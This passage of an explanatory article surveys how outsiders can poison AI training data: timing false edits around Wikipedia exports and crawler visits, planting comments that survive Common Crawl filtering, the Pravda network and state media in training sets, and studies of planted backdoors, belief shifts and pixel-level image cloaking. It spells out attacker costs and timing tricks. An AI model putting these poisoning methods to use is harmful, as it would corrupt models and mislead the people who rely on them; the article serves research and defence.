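The new exports draw on central tables instead of going through the live site article by article. One table holds the current version of every page, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes it as updated daily. The export jobs start on the 1st of each month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes a full run in which English Wikipedia's complete edit history took just over 26 hours to export.

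This probably makes the timing formula from 2022 obsolete for the new files, because the cut-off for an edit depends on when the table last took in edits, not on when the export reaches the article. Frontrunning may not become harder, because if one cut-off applies to every article, an attacker has to find only that one instead of millions. The task entries don't give the cut-off.

They don't mention poisoning, random order or a review period either. The stated aims are simpler code and more reliable files, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* adds guaranteed service levels. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, aimed to publish with a delay of at most two days. Exporting the English history takes 26 hours, so that limit would leave little room to hold it for a day as well.

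Wikimedia has deprecated the old system's files of full edit histories and of all current pages, but an engineer confirmed on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove its file that contains mainly articles. That file is a natural choice for training on Wikipedia text. Unless Wikimedia has changed the order in which the old software does its work, the 2022 attack may still apply to it.

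### Other schedules an outsider could learn

Common Crawl also runs on a rough timetable, starting a new crawl about once a month. The one that ran from 24 September to 8 October 2022 collected 3.15 billion pages. An outsider could learn a crawl's dates but would find it much harder to predict the day, let alone the hour, when the crawler would visit a given page. A two-week window therefore offers some protection for pages where someone quickly removes false text.

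Most web pages have no such moderators. A site's owner can leave false text up until the crawler arrives, and can see from the server's logs when it does. Common Crawl's index is public, so anyone can look up which sites its crawler has visited. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of the index for 84 cents. But over 90% of the crawler's recorded traffic to the expired domains they bought went to a single domain, perhaps because the crawler gives lower priority to sites that have repeatedly failed to respond.

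Search indexes have a similar weakness, though it affects retrieval and not the model itself. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) points out that if a page is false when a search engine indexes it, the false version can affect answers until the page is indexed again. Apple's assistant Siri once showed users vandalised text from Donald Trump's Wikipedia page.

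Developers of open models often say which data they used. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that projects such as Olmo and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools. An outsider could use this information to guess which sources the next version will draw on, though the paper does not settle how much that would help an attacker.

An intelligence service's collection software may reveal part of its schedule. If the software visits a small news site at 02:00 every night from the same few internet addresses, the site's owner can see the pattern in the logs without knowing who is behind it. The owner could then show false text for ten minutes a night and the real front page for the rest of the day. Someone who only posts on a social media platform can't see these logs, and a service that buys its data from a vendor makes no visits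 of its own. An intruder in the service's collection system might be able to read the schedule directly.

A service could use both defences proposed for Wikipedia. If it visited pages at random times, it would probably miss a swap that lasted ten minutes. It could also delay training without delaying its analysts, who could read each post on arrival while the training copy was held for a week. The software could then fetch the page again and flag anything that had changed or disappeared. This check would miss a false post planted by a channel's owner who had no reason to correct it, because the two copies would match.

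## Can fake accounts and mass-produced websites get their text into training data?

Many blogs and news sites let visitors comment, and a crawler that copies an article usually copies the comments below it. So an attacker doesn't need to own a website or know when the next snapshot will be taken. Spammers have used software to post on other people's pages for decades. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimate how often text planted this way would enter a language model's pretraining data. They chose to study comments partly because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection used to train the open model Olmo 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%.

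### From comment box to training set

The inclusion probability is the chance that content an attacker tries to plant on a page ends up in the final training set. Graf and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text. Captured text must then pass the developer's filters.

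The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took stored copies of pages and replaced the existing comments with planted ones, which were question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the published rates shows what would happen to a million crawled pages:

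| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain gives 0.13%.

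The filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the result. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and the researchers do not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how often they got through. Whether a comment gets through seems to depend mainly on the page around it, which the attacker doesn't control.

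### What 0.13% means for an attacker

The 0.13% inclusion probability is for one page drawn at random from the crawl, including the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who tried 1,000 such pages could expect to get one or two documents into the training set. Getting *n* documents in takes about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could give a model a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.

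Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. This comparison applies only to an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. Common Crawl's October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages, so at the same rates that attacker would have to comment on more than 70 million of them.

Most of the 190,000 attempts would take little work, because they end as soon as the attacker's software finds that a page has no comments. At the study's rates, only about 6,300 would involve posting anything. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count from the same crawl, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment system (23%) accepted comments without one. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the later steps as often as the rest, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Getting the 250 documents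 included would then take about 820,000 attempts, still within the researchers' range of 100,000 to one million.

Even these numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. A stored page doesn't show whether the site blocks automated posting or has a moderator who approves each comment. The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common blogging software, with the default settings. They sampled pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns to a page, or returns before the comment appears. The filter rates come from a single pipeline, and large commercial developers use their own crawlers and unpublished filters, which could be stricter or looser.

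Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents. Random characters, which an attacker might plant to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and a trigger string in 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore make an attack that needs a trigger take about 15 times as much work, but it would do much less to stop a fluent false claim. In the team's training experiments, claims of this kind shifted the preferences of small models.

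### Why advertisements fail as a route

An outsider can also put text on thousands of other people's pages by buying advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code.

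The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs JavaScript. This time most of the slots filled, but 76% of them loaded the advertisement in a separate frame, whose text is not part of the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself, but that text was only Google-generated topic suggestions and stray code.

They left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly in the page. A crawler can copy this paid text as it would any other article.

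### Pravda's websites in Common Crawl

Operators who run their own websites don't need to post their text in comment sections. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish posts from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts just over 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites in 47 languages. About 18,000 more appear each day. The French government's disinformation watchdog, VIGINUM, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

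The network's software translates and posts the material automatically. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab, follows one story. The website of a Belgian entertainment radio station carried an unsupported report that President Zelenskyy had described the front as catastrophic in a call with Belgium's prime minister. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels posted it in a total of 11 languages. Developers usually remove duplicates from their training data, but software that looks for matching text would not normally recognise a translation as a copy.

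For its April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. The archive held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English alone a year later. The English-language site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy, and DFRLab thinks the crawler had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable. Links from other websites may have contributed. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

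Forty thousand pages is still less than 0.002% of the size of one monthly crawl. It is also a small part of what the network publishes, since its English-language hub had published 2.4 million articles by late October 2026. DFRLab nevertheless expects the material to "almost certainly skew" what future models say on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit didn't test this. The effect would depend on how many pages get past a developer's filters and how much else the training data contains about the subject. A skew seems more plausible for a data void, where few reliable documents exist, than for the war as a whole.

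DFRLab also considers it almost certain that the network's operators mean to influence language models. The evidence of intent is more direct for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the agency, including plans for websites that imitate Wikipedia. In a planning document on Germany, the agency claims to have finished 200,000 web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. The document doesn't name the websites, so outsiders can't check the figure. By "training", the agency may also have meant getting the articles into chatbots' web searches, which would make this an attack on retrieval. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israel-funded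 think tank that targets retrieval with mass-produced, AI-written essays.

### Which texts a model could complete

DFRLab used a completion test to look for signs that a model had trained on propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued in the original words. The team chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been trained for conversation, because such training can hide what a model has memorised. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda and tested older material instead.

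The clearest result involved an article that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published in January 2023. The article repeated the Kremlin's false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When given the article's opening, Llama completed the rest almost word for word.

Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, left much more in Common Crawl's archive, which saved nearly 10,000 pages from the campaign's news site RRN during 2023. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the content.

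Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other labels. Common Crawl had indexed many of the network's websites, but the saved pages that DFRLab opened contained no article text because the sites loaded their articles through JavaScript. Press releases on the same domains didn't depend on JavaScript, and Llama reproduced almost exactly a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

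The number of archived pages was therefore a poor guide to what the model had memorised. Repetition may explain the RT result, since models memorise a text more easily when they train on it many times. FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the dataset repeatedly. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual version. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million.

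### What a completion test cannot show

A model can learn from a page without memorising its wording, so a failed completion doesn't prove that the page was missing from the training data. Meta may have filtered out RRN, or Llama may have trained on some of RRN's pages without memorising them. This test could not show which happened, though DFRLab is right to conclude that archiving by Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will train on a page.

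A model's ability to complete a passage also doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Some passages remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, while others, such as counting sequences, were easy to predict. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the new models completed only about 1% of the passages.

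Nobody could guess a whole RT article from its first sentence, so Llama had almost certainly trained on some version of it. The test doesn't show which version. The CGTN notice also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes press releases, so the model could have learned it from there instead of from Glassbridge.

DFRLab reports individual examples, which makes it hard to tell whether models completed propaganda more readily than other text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *State media control influences large language models*. They picked 20-word phrases that distinguish Chinese state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models supplied the rest between 3% and almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state phrases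 were also harder to predict, so easy wording doesn't explain the result.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that samples many completions instead of one and measures how much each overlaps with the real text. It needs only the model's output and can detect partial memorisation that a test for exact matches would miss. But a high score wouldn't identify the web page responsible, or show that the model gives the article's claims as its own answer when a user asks about the subject.

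### State media already in the training data

Governments can get their text into training sets without disguised websites. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long runs of words from two collections of state-coordinated news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

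Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked those domains would still train on most of the documents. The remaining 88% were on other sites, where people had presumably copied the text for their own reasons. Text from a mass-produced website can spread the same way, but such a site starts with a much smaller audience than a national news agency.

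Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, about 200 times as many as the Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The comparison is rough because FineWeb covers 12 years and contains many repeats, but it suggests that Pravda adds little to what English-language models can already learn directly from Russian state media. Pravda's copies would matter more if a developer had blocked RT and the news agency TASS but not the sites that republish them.

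Smaller languages offer less protection against planted text. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half came from outlets under government control. Li and colleagues did not look for fake websites, but a fake site in Uyghur would benefit from a scarcity of text like that in Oromo.

Planted content can also become more prominent when publishers withdraw their own. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under an older classification of the same outlets, it rose from 33% to 82%. The latest jump occurred mainly because pages from editorially independent public broadcasters fell several-fold as publishers opted out of crawling. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking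 by news sites may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised material.

### Fake accounts on social platforms

Coordinated inauthentic accounts pose as independent people but share one operator. Their comments on open blogs have to pass the steps that Graf and colleagues measured. Posts on the large platforms can reach training data in fewer steps. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), and Meta and X train models on their own users' public posts. A licensed feed doesn't depend on a crawler finding the page or on software extracting the comment from it, so a fake post in the feed only has to pass the filters.

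Novaknown notes that Reddit demands proof of a human user only from accounts that already look automated to the company. Marketers have a strong reason to exploit this, because Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the company's attempt to stop them. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit now removes nearly two million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20%.

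Fake votes can affect training as well as search, because developers sometimes use votes as a sign of quality. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so a few fake accounts could have got a page into the dataset by linking to it and upvoting the post.

Platforms usually measure fake activity by counting what they remove. Outside researchers look for groups of accounts that post the same text or links at almost the same time. Both methods miss whatever they fail to detect. If a platform removes *R* fake items and catches a fraction *d* of them, the number it leaves behind is

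*R* (1 − *d*) / *d*

Reddit removes two million votes each day. If those were 90% of the fake votes, about 220,000 fakes would remain. If they were only half, two million would remain. Without knowing what share of fakes Reddit catches, we can't use the removal count to work out how much fake activity a developer collects. Removal may also come too late, like a correction to Wikipedia made after the dump.

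A better measurement would count the posts in a finished training set that came from accounts a platform had already identified as fake. DFRLab's audit is a partial equivalent for websites, but nobody appears to have published such a count for accounts on Reddit, X or Facebook.

We can learn little from the comment study's 0.13% about an intelligence service that collects posts itself. Its software may follow particular accounts, in which case getting a fake account onto the list is the hardest step. The service may also filter less strictly, because an analyst could want the short, misspelled posts from a war zone that a web-quality classifier might throw out. If twenty fake accounts described the same army lorries at a level crossing in slightly different words, a duplicate filter might keep all twenty posts, and a model trained on them would treat them as separate examples.

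## What does planted text change in a trained model?

Planted text that gets past a developer's filters can give a model a backdoor, which changes its behavior only when a trigger is present, or a belief shift, which changes what it tends to say about a subject without any trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues produced both in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). One of their models answered ordinary requests normally but wrote gibberish whenever a particular string followed the request. Another, asked whether Texas is larger than California, replied that Texas was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

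In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger-based backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They did not test belief shifts, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents would cause one.

### Why a belief shift is closer to steering an assessment

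Suppose someone wants analysts to conclude that a militia has left a minor port. A model with that belief shift would tend to give that answer whenever an analyst asked about the port. The attacker wouldn't need to know who was asking or how they phrased the question, or do anything more after training.

A backdoor fits this aim badly, because analysts have no reason to type the trigger. An attacker could instead put the trigger in public posts that the service collects, so that a poisoned classifier marks those posts as irrelevant. This would hide the posts from analysts, but it would not change a model's answers about the port. The attacker would also have to keep publishing an odd string that somebody might notice.

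Belief shifts have drawbacks for an attacker too. Anyone who asks the right question can see the false belief, whereas a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. Zhang and colleagues could not tell their models that had been trained to write gibberish from clean ones when the trigger was absent. A false claim also has to compete with everything else the training data contains about the subject, while an invented trigger string does not. Belief shifts are therefore probably easiest to plant in a data void, a subject with little existing text, where few testers would know the right answer either.

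All of this is reasoning about intelligence work from civilian experiments, most of which concern far duller subjects than militias.

### Teaching a model to prefer Citroen

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues measured what planted comments do to a model, as well as estimating how many reach a training set. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned model was trained on only one of these pairs. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

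For each pair of names, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. The model doesn't have to write anything in the test. For a question *x*, the researchers compare the probability that the model assigns to an answer favouring the planted name, *y⁺*, with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped, *y⁻*. The model prefers the planted name if

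log *p*(*y⁺* | *x*; θ) > log *p*(*y⁻* | *x*; θ)

and its score is the share of comparisons in which this is true. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The belief shift is the poisoned model's score minus that of a clean model of the same size.

The researchers ran the test twice, before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning on example requests and answers that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At 1.3 billion parameters and a 0.1% rate, the score before tuning was 71.5%, compared with 52.5% for the clean model, a shift of 19 points. After tuning, the shift was 2.6 points. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of names, at the lowest and highest rates:

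| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

### How much planted text a shift takes

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given rate a larger model also trained on more planted text. We can use this to roughly check whether the share or the amount of planted text matters. At a 0.01% rate, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000, and its score rose by 11.1. With ten times as much planted text, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6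 points.

Not every pair of models matches this well, and Graf and colleagues don't make the comparison themselves. But before tuning, the shift seems to follow the amount of planted text more closely than its share of the training data, as with backdoors. If so, belief shifts don't get much harder to plant as training sets grow. The shift also levels off at around 20 points. At the highest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score rose by 19.0 points after training on about 52 million planted tokens, and the smallest model's rose by 18.6 points after training on 2.6 million.

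The planted comments in the inclusion study averaged about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so at the lowest rate the largest model would have trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 comments. At the study's inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try planting comments on about eight million pages to get that many into a training set, compared with 190,000 pages for a 250-document backdoor. The attack would produce an 11-point shift that mostly disappears after tuning.

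The researchers planted only 40 different texts for each pair of names, so each text must have appeared hundreds of times even at this lowest rate. Filters that compare whole documents would miss the copies if each one appeared under a different article. Filters that compare individual passages would be more likely to catch them.

### What remained after tuning

Ordinary training as an assistant removed most of the effect, even though Graf and colleagues did not try to correct the planted preferences. The tuning data contained no planted text. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%.

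With so few test questions, a difference of 2.6 points could easily be chance. All three poison rates also shifted the largest model's score by nearly the same amount, although one used 100 times as much planted text as another. But the score stayed above the clean model's in all fifteen combinations of model size and poison rate, so a small effect probably survived.

These results are for planted text written as a transcript, with each line labelled as the user's or the assistant's. A developer could filter out that format fairly easily, so the researchers also tried plain questions and answers without labels, which look more like real comments. In the largest model, the unlabelled text caused a shift of 18.2 points before tuning and −0.3 points after it.

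Some of the drop may come from a change in the test rather than from the tuning. Before tuning, the researchers questioned each model in the same format as its planted text. Afterwards, they questioned all the models in the chat format used for tuning. A preference learned from plain comments might not show up fully in a chat, even if tuning had not changed it.

Zhang and colleagues found a more persistent effect. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted text favoured one product in each of 50 comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson, and gave the wrong answer in each of 50 factual comparisons. The team then applied instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour responses people prefer. The finished models still leaned towards the planted answers on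 questions they had not trained on.

The results differ partly because the two teams define persistence differently. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after tuning, so a reliable shift of 2.6 points would qualify. The amount of planted text can't explain why they saw more persistence. If they divided it evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, while a single pair of names got 52 million in Graf's largest model. The teams also used different tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their planted text in the chat formats of five existing models. Either choice could matter, but neither team tested whether it did. Zhang and colleagues tested belief shifts only at the 0.1% rate, so their widely quoted figure of 0.001% applies only to the gibberish backdoor.

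### What state media does to a model's answers

Waight and colleagues studied text that a government had already put on the web in large amounts. Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, contains six studies, but they changed a model's training data only in study 3.

Study 1 searched CulturaX for text from state-coordinated media, and Study 2 tested whether commercial models could finish state-media phrases. Both show that such text is in training data. In CulturaX, up to 24% of documents on political subjects matched state-coordinated media, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate of 1.64%, so the higher rates are specific to politics. Neither study shows that this text changed any model's answers.

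In study 3, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had trained on very little Chinese, on one of three collections. The first held news articles scripted by the Chinese government. The second held unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third held ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers then gave every version the same instruction tuning, mostly in English.

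The researchers asked the original and further-trained models 144 political questions about China, in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged which model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. An answer could be more favourable than the original's without praising the government.

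All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it separates the effect of government scripting from that of training on more Chinese. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted documents, its answer described China as a democratic country. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

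The experiment makes the text more influential than it would be in normal pretraining. The researchers trained on the scripted news last, without mixing in other text, and models tend to retain more of what they trained on recently. To save computing power, the researchers also updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They present the result as a plausible mechanism, not an estimate of what happens inside commercial models.

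The setup may be closer to intelligence work than to commercial pretraining. An intelligence service that needs a model for a particular country could continue training an open model on local-language text it has collected. Study 3 suggests that if much of that text comes from state media, a few thousand documents could noticeably change the model's political answers. It is not publicly known whether any service trains models this way.

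### Commercial models and 37 countries

In study 4, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that judges could compare each pair in one language without knowing which prompt produced which answer. For questions about China, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

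With a model as the judge, the same pattern appeared in GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The larger model from each company showed a bigger difference between the languages: 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The difference remained in Study 5, which repeated the test with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

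These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't show that state media is the reason. Chinese-language writing with no connection to the state may also be more favorable to China than English writing is, and companies may tune their models more thoroughly in English than in Chinese.

Study 6 extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government and its leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between the two languages, and some models were slightly more critical in the national language. The trend did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about China or the United States, so it isn't just that some languages produce more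 favourable answers.

The 37-country result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages. The researchers acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. Their argument seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state media, because they can't remove that text and train the model again.

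Waight and colleagues repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available when the paper came out and report that the main findings held. The newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones had. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The increase is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the test. They told the new models to continue the text without commentary and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also began counting a match anywhere in the response. They applied this rule to the old models' answers too, but those answers were shorter, so there were fewer places for a match to occur. Larger models generally memorise more, so some of the increase is probably real.

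Chinese officials scripted the articles for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Their studies are therefore evidence of what a large volume of one-sided text can do, not of a deliberate attack on a model. A government that controls its own media also has an advantage over most attackers because it can censor competing accounts, whereas someone who posts comments on other people's websites can only add text.

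### Does removing the effect take complete retraining?

Graf and colleagues' results suggest that developers can often deal with poisoned pretraining data without starting over, although the researchers write in their introduction that this "may require retraining models from scratch". In their largest model, at the highest poison rate, routine instruction tuning removed about six-sevenths of the shift, using a tiny fraction of the compute of a pretraining run.

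Further training can weaken backdoors too. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly became less reliable as they continued pretraining on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) mistakenly lists their study among those that demonstrate such survival. It also points out that earlier experiments tested only the text that chatbots produce, not the actions of AI agents.

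In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a strange string still worked after both instruction tuning and DPO, on up to 100% of prompts. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive. The reason may be that safety tuning trains models to refuse such requests, while nothing in ordinary tuning deals with the gibberish. That can't be the full explanation, because tuning also weakened a preference for Citroen that nothing in the tuning addressed.

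In study 3 by Waight and colleagues, the slant survived instruction tuning in English. Tuning on the same examples translated into Chinese reduced the slant in Chinese answers but did not eliminate it. The examples were general instructions, not corrections about Chinese politics, so the language of the tuning itself apparently mattered.

Planted text can also still affect a model that gets a low score after tuning. The models that had lost the harmful-compliance backdoor scored no worse than clean models on the researchers' safety measure, but the trigger still often made them incoherent. Retraining from scratch may not remove the effect either, because the new model will train on the planted documents again if they are still in the dataset.

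An intelligence service may therefore inherit more or less of a belief shift depending on which version of a model it starts from. Developers of open models often publish the base model as well as the tuned assistant, and a service can build a text classifier or an event coder directly on the base model. It would then skip the general tuning that removed most of the shift in Graf's experiment and instead tune the model on a few thousand labelled examples of one narrow task. None of these experiments tested whether such narrow tuning removes a belief shift. The result from study 3 suggests that if the service tunes the model in English and then uses it on posts in another language, much of the slant in that language could remain.

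## How can manipulated images mislead models trained on public pictures?

Someone who posts pictures online can mislead a model in three ways. They can change a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. They can fabricate a scene. Or they can post a genuine photograph with a false caption, date or location. In the case of the army lorries at the level crossing, they could doctor a copy of the real photograph, use AI to generate a picture of lorries that don't exist, or present a real photograph from another country as new.

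Researchers have studied pixel changes the most, largely because of face recognition. Clearview AI built a recogniser from more than three billion photographs scraped from the web, and academics responded with tools that alter people's photographs to spoil them as training data. In these studies, the "attacker" is an ordinary person hiding from surveillance, and the "defender" is the company trying to identify them. An intelligence service that scrapes faces would be in the company's position.

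### How a pixel change moves a face

A face recogniser calculates a set of numbers, called features, from each photograph. Two photographs of the same person should have similar features even if the light and the pose differ. Fawkes, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters people's photographs before they post them so that the features resemble somebody else's (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, *Fawkes*, 2020).

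The software first searches a public collection for a person whose features are very unlike the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs, *x*, with a picture of that person, *t*, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*t*)‖, subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ converts a picture into features, and ρ limits how much the picture may visibly change. The software calculates whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would bring the features closer to those of *t*, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats the process. In the experiments, it did this 1,000 times per picture.

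People don't notice because no single pixel changes much. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the model combines all of them. If a feature were a simple weighted sum of those numbers, with weights *wᵢ*, changing each number by ε in the most helpful direction would shift the feature by

ε Σ |*wᵢ*|

so many tiny changes can add up to a large shift. Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but small changes can add up in them too.

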